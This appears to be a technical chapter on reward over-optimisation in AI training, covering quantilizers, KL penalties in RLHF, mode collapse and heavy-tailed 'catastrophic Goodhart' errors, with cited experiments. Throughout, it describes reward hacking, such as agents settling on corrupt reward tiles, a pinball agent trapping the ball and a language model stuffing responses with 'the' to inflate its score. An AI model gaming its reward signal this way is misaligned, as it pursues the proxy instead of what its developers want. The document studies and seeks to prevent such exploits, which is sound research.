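The first tests of quantilizers were small. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studied agents that see a false reward in some states. Its simplest quantilising agent explores until it has visited every state, then picks a random state from those with an observed reward of at least δ and stays there.

Suppose true rewards lie between 0 and 1, a fraction f of the states may be corrupt, and at least a fraction 1 − δ of all states meet the threshold δ. The chance of picking a corrupt state is then at most f/(1 − δ), so the agent's average true reward is at least δ[1 − f/(1 − δ)]. The best threshold is δ = 1 − √f, which guarantees an average of at least (1 − √f)². If one state in a thousand is corrupt, the guaranteed average is about 0.94.

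This version depends on having many good states above the threshold. Among the four plans, any threshold above 3 leaves only the exploit.

Everitt and colleagues also showed that it matters whether an agent randomizes over actions or over states. Suppose one action leads to a good state and a hundred lead to a corrupt state with a slightly higher observed reward. A softmax policy over actions will nearly always end up in the corrupt state, while an agent that samples states has an even chance of either. Sampling states keeps the number of actions from skewing the odds, but a designer still has to decide what counts as a separate state.

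Their experiment used a small grid with one, two or four goal tiles, each worth 0.9. One corrupt tile appeared to be worth 1 but was worth nothing. They compared quantilising agents with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that learns the value of each action, and with a softmax version of it. These are the average true rewards after a million steps, over 100 runs:

| Agent | 1 goal tile | 2 goal tiles | 4 goal tiles |
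|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Softmax Q-learning | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.77 |

With four goal tiles and one corrupt tile, picking one of the five uniformly at random would average 0.72, which is close to what the agents achieved. With one goal tile, it would average 0.45, and all three agents fell short of that, two of them by a lot. Results varied between runs, with standard deviations of 0.32 to 0.45 when there were two or four goal tiles. An agent that settles on the corrupt tile gets almost nothing, so a good average can still include many such runs.

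Carey tested quantilizers in three simulated environments, using human demonstrations as the reference:

- In Mountain Car, a car between two hills should reach the finish as quickly as possible, but the proxy rewards being far to the right. The optimiser stayed on the right-hand hill without finishing.
- In Hopper, the one-legged robot should stay up and move forward, but the proxy rewards leaning forward. The optimiser leaned until it fell over.
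- In Video Pinball, the proxy is the game's score, while the true objective subtracts a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers. The optimiser trapped the ball there.

Each quantilizer was a neural network trained to copy the fraction q of demonstrations with the highest proxy scores, for values of q from 0.5 down to 0.01. Carey compared them with an optimiser trained on the proxy and with a network that imitated all the demonstrations.

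The quantilizers achieved a higher true reward than the optimisers in all three environments. In Hopper, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 also did substantially better than the imitator, but those with larger q did not. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitators.

Quantilizing worked best in Hopper, which the theory would not have predicted. Taylor's guarantee applied only in Video Pinball, because that was the only environment where the hidden reward had an upper limit. Among the human demonstrations in Hopper, leaning forward was correlated with good performance, so selecting for the proxy also selected better runs.

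Carey notes that these networks only approximate a quantilizer, since they learn from a limited sample and copy it imperfectly. Strict selection also leaves few examples to learn from. The top 1% is about four of the 380 pinball games and about 38 of the 3,835 Hopper runs. The experiments therefore support the claim that imitating people avoids some exploits more strongly than the claim that quantilizing improves on imitation.

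How to train a quantilizer is an open problem, according to a reply on Forethought's newsletter. For moderate values of q, an agent can avoid training by drawing samples and ranking them, as in Sriraman and Block's recipe. At q = 0.05, this takes a few dozen draws or more. If useful actions make up only a billionth of the reference distribution, it takes billions of draws. A system trained to find such actions faster would also have to preserve their relative probabilities under the reference distribution, because the cost bound depends on them.

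## What does the KL penalty in language-model training achieve?

Developers who fine-tune language models often subtract a KL penalty from the score, so the training objective falls as the model moves away from its starting behaviour. The penalty limits departures on average, but unlike a quantilizer, it sets no fixed cap on how much likelier one response can become. The model can therefore still learn a rare exploit if its score is high enough.

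### Learning a score from comparisons

Developers can't write down everything that makes a response good, so they learn a score from human judgements. People see two responses to the same prompt and choose the one they prefer. The standard model of these choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, set out. It assumes that each response has a true value V and that people prefer a to b with probability

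1 / (1 + exp(−[V(a) − V(b)])).

A lead of 1 gives a 73% chance of winning the comparison, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. The reward model U is a neural network with the same formula built into its training. Developers adjust it to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by maximising the sum of

−ln(1 + exp(−[U(preferred) − U(rejected)])).

Only differences between scores matter, so adding a constant to every score changes nothing.

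Some of the error comes from the annotators. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, cite studies in which annotators agreed with each other or with the researchers only 63% to 77% of the time. The comparisons also rarely include unlikely responses, because the responses usually come from the starting model. If a thousand comparisons each used two plans drawn from the four-plan reference, the exploit would appear about twice, leaving few judgements to correct its score.

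### The objective and its solution

The language model then trains to maximise

E_π[U] − τ KL(π‖π₀),

where π₀ is the model before this stage. (Most papers write β for τ.) The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, describe the penalty's main purpose as limiting the consequences of errors in the reward model, though they show that it can fail when those errors are heavy-tailed.

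As with entropy-regularised policies, the solution is the exponentially tilted reference,

π(a) = π₀(a) exp(U(a)/τ) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. The reference is now an ordinary model instead of a uniform distribution, so splitting a plan into variants doesn't change the result, as long as the variants share the plan's reference probability.

A response is a sequence of tokens (words or parts of words), and its log-ratio is the sum of its tokens' log-ratios. Programs can therefore apply the penalty token by token and add the reward model's score at the end, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes.

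### The four plans at τ = 2

| Plan | Proxy score | Reference probability | Tilted probability | Density ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.524 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.309 | 1.23 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.049 | 0.100 | 2.04 |
| 4 (the exploit) | 10 | 0.001 | 0.067 | 67.4 |

The average proxy score rises from 1.36 to 2.11, while the true average falls from 1.33 to 0.09, even though the KL divergence from the reference is only 0.27 nats. With a uniform reference and the same temperature, the agent takes the exploit 94% of the time, so most of the protection against the exploit comes from the reference.

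The quantilizer with q = 0.05 has a much larger KL divergence from the reference, at ln 20 = 3.00 nats. Yet it takes the exploit only 2% of the time and has a true average of 2.54. Its divergence comes from taking plan 3 twenty times as often as the reference, which is harmless. KL divergence doesn't measure harm, so a harmless change can have a larger divergence than a dangerous one.

No other temperature makes the tilted policy much better than the reference. At τ = 1, the exploit's probability is 82%. The best temperature is about 15, where the true average is 1.333, compared with 1.327 for the reference. The tilt favours the exploit so strongly that a penalty large enough to control it also prevents nearly all the useful improvement.

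The comparison changes with the exploit's proxy score. If the score is 3.5 instead of 10, tilting at τ = 2 gives the exploit a probability of only 0.28%, and if the score is 20, tilting gives it 91%. The quantilizer gives it 2% in both cases, because it is still the top-ranked plan. Tilting depends on the size of the scores and quantilizing only on their order, so a designer who fears absurdly high scores on rare actions has reason to prefer the quantilizer. Tilting looks better on this count when the errors are small and the size of a score is informative, although even with the exploit at 3.5, tilting's true average is 1.48, below the quantilizer's 2.54.

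### Is this Bayesian inference?

Korbak and colleagues point out that the tilted formula has the same form as Bayes' rule. The starting model π₀ is the prior, exp(U/τ) is the evidence, and the tilted policy is the posterior. Training approximates the posterior by minimising the KL divergence from the policy being trained to the posterior.

Korbak and colleagues argue that the KL penalty belongs in the objective because, without it, the best policy gives the single highest-scoring response every time, even if the reward is perfect. A language model that did this would no longer produce varied text. They also note that other methods of matching a target distribution work well without being reinforcement learning, and conclude that matching the distribution accounts for the success of RLHF. Their view helps distinguish choosing a bad target distribution from approximating a good one badly.

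This doesn't show that the policy is suitably uncertain about what people want. In an ordinary Bayesian update, the likelihood is the probability of an observation under each hypothesis. Here the hypotheses are responses, and the "evidence" is an assumption that the model is optimal for the reward. The formula exp(U/τ) is a chosen rule for how strongly to act on a score, and nobody has set τ by measuring how often high scores are wrong.

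Suppose two reward models give the same scores, but one was trained on a thousand comparisons and the other on a hundred thousand. The tilted policy would be the same for both, although the designer should trust the second model more. Halving τ has the same effect as counting the evidence twice. In the four-plan example, counting it once at τ = 2 raises the exploit's probability from 0.1% to 6.7%, and counting it again raises it to 82%, with no new observations.

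The designer would have to build any real doubt about the objective into U. If the designer thought the exploit equally likely to be worth 10 or −20, its expected score would be −5, and tilting at τ = 2 would give it a probability of 0.004%. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that they take the reward model as given and that their view offers limited guidance on how to set parameters such as τ.

### The 2022 experiments on over-optimisation

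In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI measured how true performance changes as a model moves away from its starting point. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They had it label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Finally, they optimised versions of GPT-3 against a proxy and tracked the gold score.

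With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, these curves fitted the gold score:

- for best-of-n sampling, d(α − βd);
- for reinforcement learning, d(α − β ln d).

Here α and β are fitted constants, and β is unrelated to the penalty. Both curves rise and then fall. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), and the other peaks where ln d = α/β − 1. Larger proxy models and more comparisons generally led to better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies did barely better than chance. Gao and his co-authors proposed the best-of-n curve based on data with n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results for n up to 60,000.

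The square root follows from a simple calculation. If scores under the reference are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, tilting raises their mean by σ²/τ at a KL divergence of σ²/(2τ²), so the gain is σ times the square root of twice the divergence. This explains the early rise in the gold score but not its later fall. Gao and his co-authors also prove that the gold score would keep rising with the proxy score if the proxy's only fault were independent normal noise. Since the gold score fell, the proxy's errors must have had some other structure.

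Most of the reinforcement-learning runs had no KL penalty. When the team added one, the model achieved a higher proxy score at a given divergence, but its gold score did not measurably improve. The penalty made training settle earlier on the same curve of gold score against divergence, so its effect on gold score resembled stopping early. Gao and his co-authors warned that this result might depend heavily on the training settings. Even in the runs without a penalty, their algorithm, PPO, limited how far each update could move the policy from a recent version.

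KL divergence was also a poor way to compare methods, because reinforcement learning used far more of it than best-of-n sampling to achieve the same change in score. A KL limit that suits one method may therefore be much too loose or too tight for another.

### Later work on the same curve

Over-optimisation can occur without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) rearranges the tilted formula to express the score as τ ln[π(a)/π₀(a)] plus a constant, then trains the policy directly on human comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the 2022 curve for reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score.

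Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the curve depends on the amount of preference data. They prove that if true rewards are independent and normally distributed, the gain over the starting model is at most

σ √(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}),

where K is the allowed KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons and p is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Beyond a divergence of roughly ln(pM), the data no longer support further gains. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million roughly doubles the divergence that the data can support, but increases the possible gain by only about 40%.

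In their experiments, proxy reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters were trained on up to 300,000 comparisons from a 70-billion-parameter reward model. The best achievable gold score grew roughly in proportion to √ln M. For the smallest proxy, this formula fitted with an R² of 0.99, compared with 0.57 for growth proportional to M. Growth proportional to ln M fitted almost as well, so the data support slow growth more clearly than the exact formula. The pattern held for best-of-n sampling and exponential tilting. As in 2022, the true objective was itself a reward model, and its errors may not resemble those of a model that learns from people.

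This gives a designer a reason to connect τ to the evidence, which the Bayesian formula doesn't supply.

Other experiments show that the results of training depend on more than the formula for the optimum. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) studied resets, which periodically replace the reference with the current model. After i complete rounds, the ideal policy is the same as if the designer had kept the original reference and divided τ by i. In practice, lowering τ on that schedule beat a fixed τ, but resets beat both. The paper's proposed explanation is that each reset keeps the policy near a region where the reward model has worked well so far.

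### Where developers keep the penalty

Use of the penalty now depends largely on where the reward comes from. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* still presents it as a typical part of RLHF, because a policy that maximises a learned reward alone may exploit the reward model's errors. Many systems trained on checkable answers no longer use it.

*DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, makes an influential argument for removing the KL penalty. Its developers trained a model to solve maths problems through long written reasoning. A response earns 1 if its final answer matches the known one and −1 otherwise. They argue that such a model has to move far from its starting point, so the penalty is unnecessary. They also chose a rule-based reward because a model in training can exploit a learned reward model. Their system scored 50% on a 2024 competition exam, compared with 30% for a basic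 version of GRPO, a common training algorithm that compares several responses to the same problem. In their breakdown, they attribute the gain to other changes and don't isolate the effect of removing the penalty.

*UloRL* (2025), another system for training long reasoning, also removes the KL term. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) reports that the reinforcement-learning stage of Olmo 3, a family of models with public weights and training data, does the same. DeepSeek's V3.2 model instead used a corrected estimate of the KL divergence to stabilise large-scale training, according to *Read on DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025).

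The correction matters because many programs do not optimise the objective that their developers write down. Programs estimate the divergence from samples because there are too many possible responses to sum over. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) compared four common ways to estimate and apply the penalty. An estimator can give the right divergence on average and still push the model in the wrong direction, depending on where the program uses it. Placing the plain log-ratio directly in the loss produces a gradient that averages zero, so it imposes no real penalty. The usual GRPO arrangement also gives a biased gradient. Only subtracting the log-ratio from the reward gave an unbiased gradient when the model trained on its own fresh samples. This arrangement also led to better results on both the maths tasks used for training and unrelated science questions.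 A paper's stated τ may therefore be a poor guide to how strongly the penalty restrained the model.

A stronger penalty has a drawback even when the program works as intended. In a maths experiment from *PrAg-PO* (2026), raising the coefficient to 0.04 delayed training collapse but substantially lowered accuracy.

Dropping the penalty is reasonable when the check closely matches what the designer wants. Checking the answer to a maths problem leaves little room for error in U, although the reasoning behind a correct answer may still be bad. But a program could be written just to pass its tests, and the gap between U and V may then be large. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the objective makes no reference to the starting model when τ = 0. It therefore doesn't favour an ordinary solution over a strange one that passes the same check.

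### Does the penalty reduce diversity?

Korbak and colleagues credit the penalty with preserving the variety of a model's responses. But GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that the usual objective often has an optimum with little variety. In mode collapse, the model concentrates on one kind of response even though others are also good.

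Both positions follow from the same formula at different temperatures. The ratio between two responses' probabilities is

π(a)/π(b) = [π₀(a)/π₀(b)] exp([U(a) − U(b)]/τ).

At τ = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as common, a score difference of 0.1 makes one of two initially equally likely responses more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. If two correct answers earn the same reward, the ratio of their probabilities does not change at any τ, so a rare correct answer remains just as rare relative to a common one. At higher temperatures, tilting can increase variety. In the four-plan example at τ = 2, the entropy rises from 0.75 to 1.11 nats, partly because the agent takes the exploit more often.

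Minority preferences can also nearly disappear. Suppose 60% of people prefer one response and 40% prefer another, and the starting model produces them equally often. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the tilted odds in favor of the majority's choice are 1.5 to the power 1/τ, which gives it 60% of the probability at τ = 1 but 98% at τ = 0.1. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) derives this effect and concludes that RLHF greatly over-represents majority preferences.

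*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure towards mode collapse to maximising expected reward, and the KL penalty only counteracts it. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) reports that diversity declined continuously without a penalty, and that adding one preserved some diversity but lowered training accuracy.

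Some researchers attribute collapse to the direction of the divergence. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) argues that methods which minimise "reverse" KL, averaged under the policy, are prone to it. GX-Chen and colleagues argue that this intuition comes from models too simple to match their target, and that a flexible model can match a varied target by minimising KL in either direction. Experimental results also conflict. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) found that a penalty in the forward direction, KL(π₀‖π), kept more varied solutions and raised the chance that at least one of several attempts was correct. In *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026), reverse KL worked better for maths, probably because forward KL kept more randomness than was useful.

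Much of the loss of diversity may happen before reinforcement learning begins. Karouzos and colleagues followed several versions of Olmo 3 through training and measured how much their responses varied in meaning, averaged over 15 tasks. For the version trained to reason, training it to imitate examples from two other models removed 62% of the starting model's diversity. DPO removed another 4%, and reinforcement learning without a KL penalty restored 4%. For the version that answers directly, the three stages removed 38%, 23% and 5%. Models trained with reinforcement learning directly from the starting model kept 93%. Some of the lost variety was wrong answers, so not all of the loss was harmful.

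The comparisons can also favour conventional responses. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that annotators prefer text to which the starting model assigns high probability, even when the alternatives are equally correct. A reward learned perfectly from these comparisons would preserve this bias. The paper also found that some models' outputs are too varied for their task, so collapse is not inevitable.

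Restoring diversity can work against caution. GX-Chen and colleagues propose changing the rewards so that all responses above a threshold become equally likely, and report more varied, higher-quality results in language and chemistry models. A method that spreads probability over every high-scoring response needs accurate scores for all of them. In the four-plan example at τ = 2, a threshold of 3 would make the exploit as likely as plan 3, at 9.7% each.

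### Small divergence and forgetting

Fine-tuning can also make a model lose skills it already had. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to copy given answers. They trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on maths, science questions and tool use, then tested it on unrelated tasks. When the two methods performed similarly on the new task, reinforcement learning preserved more of the old skills.

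The best predictor of forgetting was KL(π₀‖π), measured on the new task. A curve based on this divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-classification experiment, regardless of training method, and 71% in the language models. Shenfeld and colleagues also constructed the set of correct labels closest to the original image classifier's behaviour. Training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, which suggests that distance from the original model matters more than the algorithm.

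None of their reinforcement-learning runs used an explicit KL penalty. They argue that the model stays close to the original anyway because it learns from its own responses and shifts probability gradually between them. But *The Choice of Divergence* found that, in tests on unfamiliar problems, models trained with a reverse-KL penalty still solved only about 85% of the problems they could solve before, and models trained without any penalty also forgot. The results are compatible, because reinforcement learning can cause less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning and still cause a good deal.

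Preserving a model's old skills is also a different goal from preventing it from exploiting a faulty score. The divergence that predicts forgetting averages changes in log probability over the old model's behavior, so it increases little when a rare action becomes common. For the tilted policy at τ = 2, it is only 0.11 nats, although the exploit has become 67 times as likely.

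## What happens when the errors have heavy tails?

A KL penalty can fail completely if the proxy score is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an extreme score falls more slowly than any exponential. A policy can then get an arbitrarily high average score while staying almost identical to the reference policy, and its true value hardly changes. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. If the errors are instead light-tailed and independent of the true value, relaxing the penalty raises true value without limit.

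### High scores at almost no divergence

Suppose the scores of a reference model's responses follow a Pareto distribution, in which the chance of exceeding t is 1/t² for any t above 1. The average score is then 2, and responses that score above t have an average score of 2t.

Now raise the total probability of the responses above t from 1/t² to 10/t, keep their relative probabilities, and scale down all the others to make room. The responses above t contribute (10/t) × 2t = 20 to the new average, whatever t is, so the average rises from 2 to about 22. Writing p for 10/t and q for 1/t², the divergence is

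KL = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln[(1 − p)/(1 − q)].

This is about 0.08 nats at t = 1,000 and 0.00015 nats at t = 1,000,000. Each response above t becomes 10t times as likely, but the logarithm of 10t grows slowly as t rises, and the share of responses affected shrinks in proportion to 1/t. If the chance of exceeding t were e^(−t) instead, the same change would add about 10 to the average and require about 10 nats at either threshold.

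The first theorem of Kwa and colleagues generalises this to any heavy-tailed distribution. For any target average and any positive limit on the divergence, some other distribution has an average above the target and stays within the limit. They prove this by raising the chance of exceeding t from its original value, Q(t), to k/t, which makes the divergence at most about (k/t) ln(1/Q(t)). Because the tail is heavy, ln(1/Q(t)) eventually falls below a·t for every positive a. The divergence therefore eventually falls below a·k for every positive a, so it goes to zero as t grows.

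Their second theorem is that light tails rule this out. The identity used to derive the tilted policy implies that

E_π[U] ≤ τ KL(π‖π₀) + τ ln Z,

where Z is the reference average of exp(U/τ). With a light tail, Z is finite at high enough temperatures, so a limit on the divergence also limits the average score. If scores are normally distributed, for example, a divergence of 0.00015 nats can raise the average by at most 0.017 standard deviations. With a heavy tail, Z is infinite at every temperature. The tilted policy then doesn't exist, and the penalised objective has no maximum.

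The third theorem extends the first to language models, which choose one token at a time. It assumes that the score depends only on the finished text, so one can apply the same construction to whole responses and then work out the token probabilities that produce them.

### What happens to true value

These results hold even if the error depends on the true value. If V is light-tailed, the second theorem also applies to V, so a policy with almost no divergence has almost the same true value as the reference. The policy with t = 1,000,000 scores 22 instead of 2, but the designer gains almost no true value. If V is heavy-tailed, this guarantee no longer holds, and *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, a post that presents the same theorems, notes that true value could fall without limit.

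These policies would also be hard to detect. The one with t = 1,000,000 produces an extreme response once in 100,000 tries and otherwise behaves like the reference, so someone who read a hundred responses would have a 0.1% chance of seeing an extreme one.

The fourth theorem is more encouraging. If V has no upper limit, and V and the error c are independent and both light-tailed, the true value of the best policy grows without limit as τ falls to zero. Independence helps because tilting multiplies each response's probability by exp(V/τ) × exp(c/τ), and the second factor then doesn't affect the distribution of V. True value therefore rises exactly as if the designer had tilted by V alone. If V and c are also normal, with standard deviations of 2 and 1, tilting raises the average true value by 4/τ and the average error by 1/τ.

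### Selecting only the high scores

Kwa and colleagues also studied a simpler kind of optimisation, which keeps only the responses that score above a threshold. If the error is independent and heavy-tailed, and the tail of V is sufficiently thinner, the average true value of the selected responses returns to the reference average as the threshold rises. If the error's tail is thinner than any exponential and V has no upper limit, the average true value grows without limit. (The heavy-tailed result needs a slightly stronger condition than the definition above, which the Pareto distribution meets.)

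For example, suppose V is 1 or −1 with equal odds, so the reference average is 0. These are the average true values of the responses that score at least t, for three kinds of independent error:

| Threshold t | Pareto error | Exponential error | Normal error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.76 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.76 | 1.00 |

A bad response needs an error of at least t + 1 to pass, while a good one needs only t − 1. With normal errors, the larger error is far less likely, so nearly everything that passes is good. With Pareto errors, the two errors become almost equally likely as t grows, so a high score is almost no evidence about V. El-Mhamdi and Hoang found the same patterns when the true value is spread evenly between 0 and 1. As t grows, the average true value of the responses that pass levels off with exponential errors, but with power-law errors it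 rises and then falls back to where it started.

A quantilizer also keeps the responses above a threshold, and its bound on loss still holds. With Pareto errors, a threshold of 10 keeps about 1% of responses. Their average error is 19.6, compared with 2 under the reference, and the bound allows up to 194. The bound limits the loss from error but does not guarantee any gain, and the gain is only 0.2 at this threshold and 0.02 at the next. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* points out that a fixed cap on the density ratio can still leave some gain when errors are heavy-tailed. Loosening the cap to optimise harder eventually removes that gain.

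Kwa and colleagues simulated best-of-n sampling with n up to 65,536 and independent errors. True value kept rising with n when the errors were normally distributed. In five of the six combinations with moderately heavy tails, it peaked at an n of about 100 to 1,000 and then declined. With extremely heavy tails, true value never rose noticeably above zero.

The results depend on whether the true value or the error has the heavier tail. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that if the true value's tail is much heavier, the proxy remains an excellent guide to the true value even among the highest scores. A comment on *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* argues that both tails may be about equally heavy in practice, in which case these theorems don't determine the outcome.

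### Are real reward models heavy-tailed?

Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, an OpenAssistant model with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling 7B-alpha, which has 7 billion. Each model scored 30,000 strings of 1,024 random tokens, and Starling also scored 16,000 texts written by the chat model Llama 2 7B. They compared the scores with normal and exponential distributions and applied the Hill estimator, which uses the largest values to estimate how fast a power-law tail falls. If the tail is heavy, the estimate should stabilize as the number of largest values used changes.

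The OpenAssistant scores looked roughly normal, as did Starling's scores for Llama's texts, for which the Hill estimate did not settle. Starling's scores for random tokens had a heavier tail than a normal distribution, but were compatible with either a light-tailed or a heavy-tailed distribution.

Sampling rarely reaches the far tail, so Kwa and colleagues also searched for token strings that Starling scored highly. The best one scored only about 2.2, and its log probability under Llama was −1,340. A policy that produced this string 1% of the time would have a divergence of 13.35 nats and raise the average score by less than 0.03. With the same divergence, a policy could sample only from the best two responses in a million, which would raise the average score much more. Kwa and colleagues concluded that the reward models were consistent with light tails and that their errors probably were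 too.

That conclusion covers two small models from 2024 or earlier. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports that common open reward models often look light-tailed on ordinary prompts. But ordinary prompts may be a poor guide to the extremes. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) describes nonsense that a leading reward model scored at 43.8 on average, compared with 17.5 for good answers and −3.4 for random tokens. Whether such scores make the tail heavy depends on how likely the reference model is to produce the nonsense.

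The shape of the tail may also differ between prompts. In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) estimated it separately for 500 prompts and found wide variation. But they scaled scores to between 0 and 1, so a "heavy tail" in their work means many responses close to the maximum rather than a few with enormous scores.

All these tests measure the proxy score, but an error can be huge even when the score is not. In the four-plan example, most of the exploit's error comes from its terrible true value. El-Mhamdi and Hoang likewise raise the possibility that the score has a light tail while the true value has a heavy tail of bad outcomes. A designer can't rule that out by examining scores.

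Heavy tails are also more likely in other settings. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, so an agent rewarded with trading profits would have a heavy-tailed score from the start. Agents trained in physics simulators sometimes exploit bugs that produce values thousands of times larger than normal.

### When errors depend on the true value

Light-tailed, independent errors can't explain the over-optimisation in OpenAI's 2022 experiments. Kwa and colleagues think the likeliest explanation is that the errors depend on the true value, perhaps because the features that a reward model overrates also make responses worse. They acknowledge that OpenAI's reward models might instead have had heavy-tailed errors.

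The favorable result for light-tailed errors can fail when the error depends on the true value, V. Kwa and colleagues consider a case where V is normal with a standard deviation of 1. The error is normal with a standard deviation of 2 when V lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. The proxy is right on average at every level of true value. But very high scores come almost entirely from responses with V between −1 and 1, so the average true value at those scores can't exceed 1 in the limit. If the errors were independent of V, it would grow without bound.

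A simple correlation is less troublesome. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* derives what happens when V and c are jointly normal, with variances a and b and covariance s. Among responses that score above a high threshold m, the average true value is roughly

m(a + s)/(a + b + 2s).

This is negative only if s is below −a. With a = 1, b = 4 and s = −1.5, true value falls by 0.25 for each extra point of score. But the proxy and the true value are then negatively correlated among ordinary responses too, so a designer could discover the problem before optimising. A reversal that appears only at high scores requires a more complicated dependence.

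El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a much worse case, in which the errors average zero and have the same variance at every true value, but have heavier tails where the true value is lower. Selecting for extreme scores then favours the responses with the heaviest-tailed errors, and the average true value falls without limit. A lighter power-law tail can even make the true value fall faster, as in one example from *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* where large errors occur mainly when the true value is close to its minimum.

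The comment on *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* therefore objects that one can predict almost nothing without independence. This is a fair criticism of forecasts about what optimisation will do to true value, but it doesn't affect the first three theorems, which don't assume independence.

### Would training find these policies?

The theorems show that policies with high scores and tiny divergences exist, but they don't show that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think that training with a fixed penalty would more likely increase both the score and the divergence, which might still raise true value. The policies that reach a high score with the least divergence also depend on the rarest responses. In the Pareto example, only one in a trillion responses from the reference exceeds 1,000,000, so a model that learns from its own samples would be unlikely to produce one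 early in training.

Kwa and colleagues think failure is more likely when developers hold the divergence fixed, as some do. Once a policy has found responses with very large errors, it can raise its average score by making those errors larger. It can use more of the fixed divergence for this if the quality of its other responses declines.

They tested this by training a 1-billion-parameter model on a deliberately flawed score. A reward model stood in for the true value, and they added a heavy-tailed error based on how often a response contained the word "the". The program adjusted the KL penalty to target a divergence of 0.5. Midway through training, the model still wrote reasonable text but used "the" more than usual. Later the word dominated its responses, and the proxy score passed a billion. The experiment shows that ordinary training can find such an exploit, although this one was easy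 to discover because each extra "the" raised the score.

Zhang, Li and colleagues made the tails heavy without changing how the proxy ranked responses. They raised the absolute value of each score to the power 6, 8 or 10, kept its sign, and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with a KL penalty. As the model moved away from its starting point, the score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed. Penalties that weigh large density ratios more heavily prevented the collapse.

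### Bounding the score

The simplest remedy is to bound the score, since a bounded score can't be heavy-tailed. If every score lies between −1 and 1, a divergence of d nats can raise the average by at most √(2d), which is 0.4 for the 0.08 nats in the Pareto example. The bound has to apply to each response. If the designer instead applies a bounded function to the policy's average score, Kwa and colleagues show that, when scores are heavy-tailed, a policy can get nearly all of the available reward with almost no divergence, so the near-optimal policies are no better than the reference.

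Capping scores at 3 helps in the four-plan example. Tilting at τ = 2 then gives the exploit a probability of 0.2% instead of 6.7%, and the true average rises from 0.09 to 1.50. As τ falls towards zero, the policy approaches 98% for plan 3 and 2% for the exploit, the same as the quantilizer with q = 0.05. But the designer has to know where to set the cap, since a cap of 10 would change nothing.

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, tested several ways of transforming the score while training a 2-billion-parameter model with PPO. Their method subtracts the score of a reference response and passes the difference through a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that levels off at 0 and 1. After one pass through the training data, another language model compared each trained model's responses with those of the model before reinforcement learning, with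 a correction for length. The sigmoid version won 70.8% of comparisons, and the version trained on untransformed scores won 0.1%.

Clipping scores to within one standard deviation of their running average produced a win rate of zero. That may be because the limits could rise with the scores, since lowering a fixed ceiling did help. Fu and colleagues attribute much of the sigmoid's benefit to preventing large rewards, which destabilise the part of PPO that predicts future reward. The benefit was smaller with GRPO, which has no such part. Their results therefore support bounding scores in PPO but are weak evidence that heavy tails caused the original failure.

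Bounding rewards can also introduce new errors when the true value is heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent with clipped rewards, which would have no reason to treat a ruinous loss as worse than a merely large one.

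## Do other measures of distance give stronger guarantees?

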